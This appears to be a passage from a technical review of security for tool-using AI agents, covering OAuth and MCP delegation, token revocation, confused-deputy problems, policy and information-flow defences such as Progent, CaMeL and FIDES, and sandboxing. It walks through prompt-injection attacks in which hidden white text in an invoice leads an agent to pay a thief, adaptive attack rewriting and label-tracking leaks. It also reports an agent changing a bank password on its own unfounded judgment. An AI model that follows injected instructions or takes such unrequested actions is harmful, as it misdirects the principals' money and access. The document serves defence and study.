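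The IETF draft *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026) adapts the offline approach to OAuth, with limits on which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) also aims to let the final service check, without contacting a server, that authority never grew along the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, finds that such proposals largely agree on what a chain should do, but cautions that this agreement is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

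### Inside the bank

The bank's payment service probably consists of many small programs. One checks the account, another screens for fraud and a third sends the money. If Alice's access token is passed from one to the next, it may end up in a log file or a crash report. An attacker who finds it there could use it to start a new payment for a larger amount.

Transaction tokens solve this problem. Kasselman and colleagues describe how the first program to receive the request exchanges the access token for a short-lived transaction token, which contains a unique number and details such as the amount. The other programs receive only this token. An attacker who steals it can't use it as an access token, make another payment with it, or change the payment's amount. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation reported that few systems had implemented transaction tokens.

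The bank creates the transaction token from the request it receives, so the token protects the payment only from that point on. If the request already contains the thief's account number, the bank's programs will pass it on unchanged.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's harness contains an MCP client that connects to it. MCP's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 applies OAuth to this connection.

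Its most important rule ties each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token not issued specifically for it. Without this rule, if an agent looked up exchange rates on a malicious server, the server's operator could present the agent's token to the bank and take the agent's money.

An MCP server also must not forward a token it receives. Suppose an invoice tool has to call the bank. If it passed on the agent's token, the bank would have to accept tokens issued for other services, and any tool that had ever received such a token could use it at the bank. The invoice tool should obtain its own token for the bank, for instance by token exchange.

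The Model Context Protocol always requires the client to name the intended server, but according to its documentation, this ties the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. The specification also uses bearer tokens, and an extension that would add proof of possession through DPoP was still a draft in March.

According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July revision of MCP makes six changes to authorization, all of which apply established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts. One stops clients from using one authorization server's credentials with another. Another requires a client to check which server sent an authorization response, if the response identifies its sender. Both matter because an agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and one of them may be malicious.

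The specification leaves a good deal optional:

- Authorization as a whole is optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone and still comply.
- Servers that clients reach over HTTP should follow the authorization rules, but they don't have to.
- Local servers, which run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output, should not follow them. They take credentials from their environment, which typically means a static API key in a configuration setting.

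Alice's company could therefore use MCP throughout and still have an agent that pays through a local server with a year-old key.

MCP also lets an agent request more permissions partway through a task. If a server rejects a call because the token's scope is too small, the client requests a new token that covers both the missing permission and those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but it also lets permissions accumulate. An agent that reads invoices and later makes a payment ends up with a token for both, even if it has finished reading. The shrinking rule doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what one agent can pass to another.

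### Access across organisations

The outside document service where Alice's company stores its invoices does not accept tokens from the bank's authorization server. It has its own authorization server, so Alice would normally have to log in and approve the agent there too, and do the same for every other such service the agent uses.

The identity assertion grant removes this repetition when all the services trust the same identity provider, the system that handles a company's logins. Alice logs in to the identity provider once. The agent exchanges the provider's signed statement of who she is for a grant, a short signed message addressed to the document service's authorization server. That server checks the grant and issues an access token for the document service.

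Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, is built on this grant. An administrator decides which MCP servers employees may use, and the agent's client connects to them automatically when an employee logs in. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) explains that under the older arrangement, employees had to authorize every server individually, security teams couldn't apply a consistent policy, and people could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, and the first services to accept it included Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

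The extension gives the company one place to see and withdraw access. But it also moves the decision from the user to the administrator, and it bases permissions on the user's groups and roles rather than the task. If Alice's role lets her use the document service, her agent gets that access at login, even when she only wants it to draft an email. Central control doesn't ensure least privilege, so a company that adopts this extension still has to narrow each agent's permissions itself.

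When two organisations don't share an identity provider, an agent can use a more general method called identity and authorization chaining. The agent exchanges its current token for a grant and presents the grant to the other organisation's authorization server, which issues its own token. The receiving organisation must still have some reason to trust the sending one. The OpenID Foundation's white paper gives the example of a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a client's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three, so each needs its own evidence that the client has agreed.

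### Withdrawing permission during a long task

Suppose the accounts agent is working through a backlog overnight. Its current access token expires at 22:05. So that it can work unattended, the agent also has a refresh token, a credential for obtaining new access tokens without the user. At 22:00 Alice notices something odd and withdraws her consent. The authorization server then rejects the refresh token, so the agent can do nothing at the bank after 22:05.

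The currency agent may carry on because at 21:50 it exchanged the token it had received for one that lasts an hour. If the next service only checks signatures, the new token works until 22:50. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a one-time event and doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so revoking the first doesn't necessarily revoke the second. Servers don't usually issue refresh tokens in an exchange, but the standard allows it for work that continues while the user is away. An agent with its own refresh token could continue for days unless the server had recorded that its authority came from Alice.

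Services can detect withdrawn consent immediately by using opaque tokens and asking the authorization server about each request, but every payment then depends on that server. They can also subscribe to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for security alerts. When Alice withdraws her consent, the identity provider sends a message to every subscriber. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using any cached token or earlier decision that the message makes invalid. However, subscribing is optional, and a service that hasn't subscribed will keep accepting the token until it expires.

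Tokens that agents narrow offline are the hardest to revoke, because the issuer may not know that the narrowed tokens exist or who has them. The OpenID Foundation calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". It suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the token's lifetime, to reduce the harm that can be done before a token is revoked. If the payment agent's token allows 20 payments of up to £5,000 each, a thief can take no more than £100,000, however quickly they act.

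*AgentCap* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Each time an agent presents a token, the verifier checks the signature, the narrowing of authority and the revocation status at every hop in the delegation chain, instead of relying on a stored result. If Alice withdraws the accounts agent's authority, the tokens derived from it should fail too. But the verifier needs current revocation data, so a company loses some of the benefit of being able to check tokens offline.

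Revoking a token also doesn't stop a program from running, so the company has to stop the process as well. Otherwise the currency agent can still work on data it has already downloaded and use any permissions it has that didn't come from Alice. If the company suspects that someone has compromised the agent, the OpenID Foundation advises deleting the agent's identity and notifying every connected system, because a revoked agent may still have a registration that an attacker could revive.

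### Cases that remain unsolved

The OpenID Foundation's white paper describes six situations that existing systems handle badly. Two of them, delegation across organisations and chains of agents, have received the most attention since. Enterprise-Managed Authorization now covers part of the cross-organisation problem, inside companies that have a common identity provider. The solutions proposed for chains of agents are mostly drafts and research prototypes.

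A third case is an agent that onboards a new employee over several weeks. It needs an identity that outlasts anyone's login session and a way to request approval for exceptions, such as an unusually large signing bonus. Tabata reports that MCP now documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which helps the agent keep its access during long waits. For exceptions, OpenID's CIBA protocol sends an approval request to a person's phone. Kasselman and colleagues warn that CIBA isn't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task and may need more design work.

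Agents can also act too quickly for users to approve each action. An advertising agent told to move its budget to the best-performing campaigns might make hundreds of changes in seconds. The white paper recommends setting limits in advance and having the service enforce them. Like South and colleagues, it also suggests using AI to translate an ordinary sentence into formal permissions. The user would approve the sentence, and conventional software would enforce the resulting rules. Enforcement would be predictable, but the software would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, there is no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for machines while keeping the description understandable to users.

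Delegation is even riskier when an agent controls physical equipment, such as a city's water network. The agent's permissions then have to include safe reservoir levels and pressures. A token can hold these limits, but engineers have to work them out first.

The last case is an agent that serves several people at once. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a company chat channel and lets it use her access to answer questions. A colleague asks about pay, and the agent reveals salaries that only she may see. OAuth assumes that one user delegates authority to one client, so it has no standard way to represent a group. The cautious rule would give the agent only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares:

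P(agent) = P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n)

If the agent has only the permissions that all twelve members share, it may be unable to answer most questions, because one member is a new intern. Giving it the combined permissions of all twelve would make it far more useful but would also leak the salaries to members who aren't allowed to see them. In March 2026, five months after the white paper, the foundation told NIST that current frameworks still had no mechanism for either choice.

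## Deciding which actions and data flows to allow

Even with its own certificate and a short-lived token, the accounts agent can still pay the thief. The bank's checks establish who is asking and what kind of action they may take, but establishing whether the company would want this payment to go to this account requires a rule about the payment itself.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

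One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to change the billing records, but the operating system only checked whether the compiler had that right. The compiler overwrote the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Nobody had broken in, and the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but no way to specify which authority applied to a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users could legitimately send output to SYSX, and SYSX held other sensitive files besides BILL. Tymshare then let the compiler specify which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version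 Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The accounts agent is in the same position as the compiler. Someone with no right to spend the company's money gives it an account number, as the customer gave the compiler a file name, and the agent uses its own legitimate permission to pay that account. The bank checks the authority of the program making the request, not of the person who chose the payee. The agent is also easier to confuse, because any text it reads can affect any part of its next tool call, whereas Tymshare's customer could exploit only the file name.

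### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Many companies use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs. For example, Alice's role as an accounts clerk lets her pay invoices, and her agent gets a similar role. This is easy to administer, but a role permits a kind of action, so one that lets the agent pay a supplier also lets it pay a thief.

Attribute-based access control evaluates facts about each request, such as the amount, the payee, the time of day or the type of program making it. With a reliable list of suppliers' accounts, it can refuse a payment to the thief's account and allow one to the supplier's.

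Hardy's solution was capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would have had one capability for STAT, and the customer would have supplied another for the output file. The customer had no capability for BILL, so they couldn't have passed one to the compiler. Similarly, the bank could issue the accounts agent a separate payment capability for each registered supplier. The account number in the white text would be useless, because the agent would have no capability for that account. An access token restricted to one supplier's account works in much the same way.

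Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from lists of permissions. But their proof doesn't settle which one an agent should use. If an agent has capabilities for paying 200 suppliers, hidden text might still lead it to pay the wrong one. To prevent this, whoever files an invoice would have to attach the capability for that supplier, and the agent would have to receive no others.

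### One rule, and what gets past it

An attribute rule for the accounts agent might look like this:

```
allow pay(account, amount, invoice) when
    account is a registered supplier account
    and amount <= 5000
    and invoice is on file
```

It stops some attacks and misses others:

| Attack or mistake | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White text gives the thief's account | Yes | The account isn't registered |
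| An invented company sends an invoice | Yes | It has no registered account |
| An email demands payment without an invoice | Yes | There is no invoice on file |
| White text diverts the payment to another registered supplier | No | The rule doesn't link the account to the invoice |
| The agent pays an £8,000 invoice in two halves | No | Each payment meets all three conditions |
| A thief persuades an employee to register a new account | No | The account is now registered |
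| A real supplier bills for goods it never delivered | No | All three conditions are true |
| White text tells the agent to ignore an invoice | No | The rule can refuse a payment but can't cause one |

More conditions would fix some of these. The rule could require the account to belong to the supplier on the invoice, and could add up everything paid against that invoice. To catch the false invoice, it would also have to require a purchase order and a record that the goods arrived. This would be an improvement, because a dishonest supplier would then need an accomplice in the warehouse, but the rule would still depend on someone reporting the delivery truthfully. It would also start to resemble Tymshare's, where each new restriction broke some legitimate program.

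The facts must come from somewhere the attacker can't write. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. This stops the model from getting a payment approved by asserting that the supplier is registered. But the text of an invoice, which an attacker can write, is also a real tool result, so the company still has to specify that account numbers come from the database.

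### Checking every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put rules of this kind between an agent and its tools. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments:

```
allow send_payment
    when { account in ["20481177", "31560924"] and amount <= 5000 }
    fallback return "This payee is not approved."
```

For each proposed call, Progent finds the rules for that tool and applies the ones that forbid calls first. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can continue its task. The check doesn't use a model. A rule's conditions can only use constants and the call's own arguments, so a rule can't look up whether an invoice is on file. Somebody has to put the current invoice numbers into the rule.

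In Progent, that somebody is usually a language model. It writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. As results arrive, it can propose changes. A conventional program called an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any call that the new policy P′ would allow and the old policy P would not. If there is none, then

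A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Progent applies such a narrowing automatically, while any expansion needs approval. If white text tricks the model into adding the thief's account to the approved list, the solver will detect the expansion.

This guarantee depends on the first policy. Alice's request, "pay this month's invoices", contains no account numbers, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. If the agent then reads the white text, the model could restrict payments to the thief's account alone. Progent would apply this change without asking anyone, because it narrows the policy. The company can prevent this with one of Progent's generic policies, which are written by people and apply to every task. A generic policy forbidding payments to unregistered accounts would hold whatever the model wrote.

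Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

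In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, and the results mostly measure how well a model writes policies. The first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. About 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to review.

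Both benchmarks use attacks written in advance, but real attackers revise theirs. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack repeatedly, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also withstood the rewritten attacks. Against PIGuard, a filter that detects injected text, the success rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

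Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some text asked. An instruction like "deal with the emails from suppliers" gives an attacker much more room to influence what the agent does than "Pay Acme £4,200 for invoice 1182", and it gives Progent little to base a policy on.

### Who writes the policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that such systems' guarantees hold only if the policy is correct. Agents have no fixed set of actions for which experts could write rules once, so the paper calls for software that translates ordinary language into formal policies and verifies the translation. This is still an open research problem.

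*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because if a model updates the policy, security depends on that model ignoring malicious instructions in tool results. Progent's solver answers the second objection when a careful person reviews expansions of the policy, but not when a change narrows the policy in a misleading way or when the user approves everything.

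Several systems from 2026 have a model draft the rules and conventional software do the checking. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, records of normal tasks and attacks that got through. A solver then searches the rules for gaps and contradictions and returns a concrete example of each, which the model uses to revise them. *NOMOS* starts from a company's written policy, and its finished checks take microseconds because they don't call a model. But if the policy doesn't mention refunds, for example, the rules won't cover them.

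Deterministic enforcement doesn't make a policy correct, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends tests written by people who didn't write the rules. It also recommends mutation tests, in which developers introduce errors into the rules to see whether the tests catch them. For the accounts agent, a tester might delete the condition about registered accounts and confirm that at least one test fails.

Policies that are too strict can also result in no protection. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) found in field tests that generated policies that were too narrow made the agent so much less useful that developers switched the protection off entirely.

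The company can reasonably write and test a few permanent rules about its most serious risks, such as payments to unregistered accounts, and let a model draft narrower rules for each task within those limits. If the model writes a bad rule, the agent may fail at its task or misuse a permitted action, but it still can't pay an unregistered account.

### Labels on data

The rules above depend on what a tool call contains. Rules in information-flow control also depend on where the contents came from. Software labels each piece of data and carries the label along as the agent copies, combines or summarises the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label.

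An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Alice's request and the supplier database are trusted, and an emailed invoice is untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

The join, written ⊔, gives the label of combined data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the join of two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Alice and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Chloe may read the payroll, only Ben may read a summary of both.

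Rules can then refer to labels. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The company can also require the payee to come from trusted data but let the payment reference come from the invoice. Another rule allows the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The system doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it gives an honest supplier's note and the white text the same label.

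Everything in a language model's input can influence its output, so the output's label has to be the join of the labels on all of that input. An ordinary agent then can't pay anyone once it has opened an invoice, as with David C's rule about dropping privileges. The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this by using two models. A planning model chooses the tools but doesn't read untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL and FIDES both build on this pattern.

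### CaMeL: writing the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works. In the invoice example, the steps would be:

1. The planning model reads Alice's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't read the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
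3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns values such as a supplier name and an amount.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and, unlike Hardy's, don't grant access to anything.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is also a Python function, on the labelled arguments.

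The program might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_attachment("invoice_1182.pdf")
details = ask_quarantined(invoice, "supplier and amount")
account = supplier_database.find(details.supplier)
pay(account, details.amount)
```

The white text reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return a false amount or the wrong supplier, but it can't add a fifth line to the program or replace the database lookup. If the planning model had taken the account number from the invoice, the label would have shown its source, and the policy could have refused the payment.

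A plan made in advance can't handle every task. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the planning model would have to read the email to know which tools it needs. Checking policies at each call may also block a task after earlier steps have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can check the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and provides a multi-agent version of AgentDojo for testing it.

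Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. In one, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and the agent can email it to an outsider. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause enough retries can recover all of it.

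Neither leak lets an attacker choose a payee, but both expose secrets and show how easily label tracking can miss a path. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its label rules sound in Lean, a proof-checking language. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step like an ordinary agent:

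1. The harness labels each result as a tool returns it.
2. If a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it.
4. If the planning model opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted.
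5. Before every tool call, the harness checks the labels against the policy.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES can change its plan after it learns something, at the price of losing permissions if it opens untrusted text.

The agent takes the supplier's name from the invoice, so the name it uses for the database lookup is untrusted. In FIDES, a tool's result takes on the labels of its inputs, so the registered account number becomes untrusted too. A strict rule would then block a legitimate payment.

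FIDES gets around this by restricting what the quarantined model can return. A yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list carries very little information, so it has little room for an attacker's instruction. The label records this restriction, and a policy can accept such values even though they are untrusted. If the quarantined model could only choose from a list of registered suppliers, for example, the white text might cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to the thief.

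### Security gained and usefulness lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
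| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label rules | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful. Hiding the text recovered some of that usefulness, but FIDES still completed only 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Many of the failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids. A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1 and the rules switched off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

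The result of zero successful attacks also depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, and if it mistakenly trusts a database that suppliers can edit, the rules will let through an attack placed there.

Published results vary on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *ATrust* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On banking tasks, attack success fell from 18.75% to zero and task completion fell only from 62.5% to 56.25%, but on travel tasks completion fell from 55% to 5%. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on banking tasks.

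*ATrust* also tested a newer model, Kimi K2.5, without any defence. The model completed 90% of tasks, and 8.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46.7% for GPT-4o. Better models clearly help, but the test used fixed attacks, and a success rate of one in twelve is still far too high for an agent that can move money.

Running a second model and writing longer plans also cost money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over a set of test runs, input rose from 1.8 million to 3.0 million tokens, and output rose from 13,120 to 456,105, about 35 times as many. Most of the output was plans, since a program written in advance has to cover every window or message that might appear. The total cost was $5.40, and adding a check for manipulated pages raised it to $11.57. FIDES also needs extra model calls, and its designers say they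 haven't optimised it for efficiency.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to label-based designs. A protected agent fails a task if a rule blocks it, while researchers let the unprotected agent act without restriction. In practice, companies don't give unprotected agents that freedom. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. A fairer comparison would count those interruptions.

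### Asking a person

Kolluri and colleagues counted them on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action, while the others had to ask only when an action broke a label rule.

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
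| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES, tells the planning model which rules apply so that it can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted rather than give ten separate approvals. This is convenient, but it makes the single decision far more important. If Alice endorses an invoice without noticing the white text, the agent can act on that text freely.

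People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. NIST compares this consent fatigue to a known attack on login systems, in which someone with a stolen password sends the victim one confirmation request after another until the victim taps "approve". An agent that asks too often gets its user into the same habit of approving requests, even without an attacker. The company's records would then show that Alice approved a payment she never really considered.

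Kolluri and colleagues assume that people always reject harmful requests, so their results measure how often an agent has to ask, not how well people answer. The case for label rules is still strong, because people are likely to give less attention to 48 requests, most of them routine, than to 17 about actions that broke a rule. The request should also show where the data came from. Alice can judge little from "Pay £4,200 to account 73320418?", but "This account number comes from the invoice and differs from the supplier's registered account" gives her a reason to stop.

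Where Alice clicks also matters. Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window, and the harness records the answer. The bank can't verify that answer, and an agent that can alter the harness could fake it. Kasselman and colleagues state in their IETF draft that such a click does not count as authorization by itself. The agent must then obtain approval from the authorization server, for example by having the server send a request to Alice's phone. The server makes the final decision, and the bank receives proof of it.

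The company could let the accounts agent make payments to registered accounts without approval and block payments to unregistered ones. It could require approval only for changes to a supplier's bank details, with a second employee confirming each change by calling a number already on file. These changes are rare, and a thief would need one to divert a payment.

### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

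Even a perfect policy leaves the agent to choose among permitted actions, and an attacker can influence that choice. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. They removed from their tests two travel tasks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Since the user had asked for a hotel booking, no rule about tools could distinguish a good choice from a manipulated one. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as one that makes it leave a supplier's complaint out of a summary.

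Agents can also make bad choices without an attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them, but it showed the amounts and dates. In the run that Costa and colleagues describe, the model decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. If the large payment had been the monthly rent, the agent would have changed the password for no reason, and the policy would still have allowed it.

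## Sandboxing the agent's code and tools

The harness can check the amount and account number in a payment call, but a call to a command-line tool contains a line of text that can start almost any program on the machine. Suppose suppliers send invoices in so many formats that Alice's company gives the accounts agent a command line to unpack and convert them. With that one tool, the agent can also read Alice's other files, delete them, install software, contact outside computers and edit the harness's settings. The company could have withheld each of these abilities if they had been separate tools.

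Rules about the text of a command do little to restrict an agent. If a rule forbids a program by name, the agent can run a renamed copy or write a few lines of Python that do the same job. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore treats a command's text as a warning sign and relies on the operating system to limit what the agent can do.

A program can do calculations on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A request to the kernel is called a system call. A sandbox restricts which system calls a program can make or what those calls can reach, and the restrictions also apply to any program that the first one starts.

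### From file permissions to virtual machines

File permissions are the oldest restriction. Every running program belongs to a user account, and the kernel checks whether that account may read or change a file. If the accounts agent runs under its own user account instead of Alice's, it can open only the files the company has shared with that account. The check adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't stop the agent from using the network.

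Namespaces give a group of programs its own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, list of running programs and network connection. A container, such as one made with Docker, combines namespaces with a packaged set of files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened container with no network, a read-only file system, no administrator privileges, and limits on memory and the number of processes. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape from any of them.

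System-call filters reduce how much of the kernel a program can attack. Linux provides them through seccomp, and Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls. The filter can't check which file a program is trying to open, because the call contains only the memory address of the file's name. A supervising program could look up the name and then let the call proceed, but another part of the sandboxed program might change the name before the kernel reads it. Wang and Zheng's supervisor avoids the same problem with network addresses by copying the address, checking the copy and opening the connection itself.

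Landlock, another Linux mechanism, is better suited to restricting file access. Without administrator rights, the harness can give the kernel a list of directories that a program may read or write and network ports it may use, and the program can't lift these limits later. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces similar limits through a profile of rules that can match file names by pattern. Landlock has no such patterns, so it can't exclude one file from a directory it otherwise allows. Both run inside the host's kernel and offer no protection if that kernel has an exploitable flaw.

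Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock with seccomp and can split a job into stages with different limits. For example, one stage could unpack an invoice without network access, and a second stage with network access would receive only what the first passed on. The kernel can then enforce the separation that the dual LLM pattern requires.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so malicious code would first have to exploit gVisor and would then still have only limited access to the host's kernel. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at about full speed under gVisor and simple system calls take about twice as long, but work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

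WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that originated in web browsers. WebAssembly code can't make system calls and can only use functions that the surrounding program provides. *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a blog post, puts WebAssembly's start-up time below a millisecond and its memory overhead below 1 MB. The code shares a process with the software that runs it, so its confinement depends on that software being correct. Most command-line programs need changes before they can run as WebAssembly. The format would suit a small function that parses invoices better than an agent that needs a full set of tools.

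A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. It and the host share the physical machine and the hypervisor, which is the software that creates and separates virtual machines. Firecracker simulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack, and it can boot a virtual machine in under 125 ms with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the hypervisor and the code that simulates the devices.

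Wang and Zheng compare approximate start-up times:

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Kernel the code runs on |
|---|---:|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | The host's |
| bubblewrap (namespaces and seccomp) | 30 ms | The host's |
| Docker | 300 ms | The host's |
| gVisor | 200 ms | gVisor's, on top of the host's |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Its own |

By these figures, Firecracker isolates code better than Docker and also starts faster. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At thirty a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would add nine seconds. Many agents can avoid this delay by keeping one container for the whole task. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) tested three models and found that running code took only about 2% of the total time. Each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, and 512 of them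 used 5% of a large server's memory. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that saved snapshots can cut a virtual machine's boot time to milliseconds, but that connecting the agent's tools still causes a delay.

### What coding agents use

Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At first, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and that consent fatigue appeared within weeks.

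In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project's directory and a few others, and can reach the network only through a proxy that checks the destination, so Claude Code can run them without asking the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. But the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, and an attack that stays within the sandbox's limits no longer triggers a prompt.

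When it announced the sandbox, Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its documentation from October 2026 states that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary", and Anthropic lists several gaps there:

- The sandbox is off by default.
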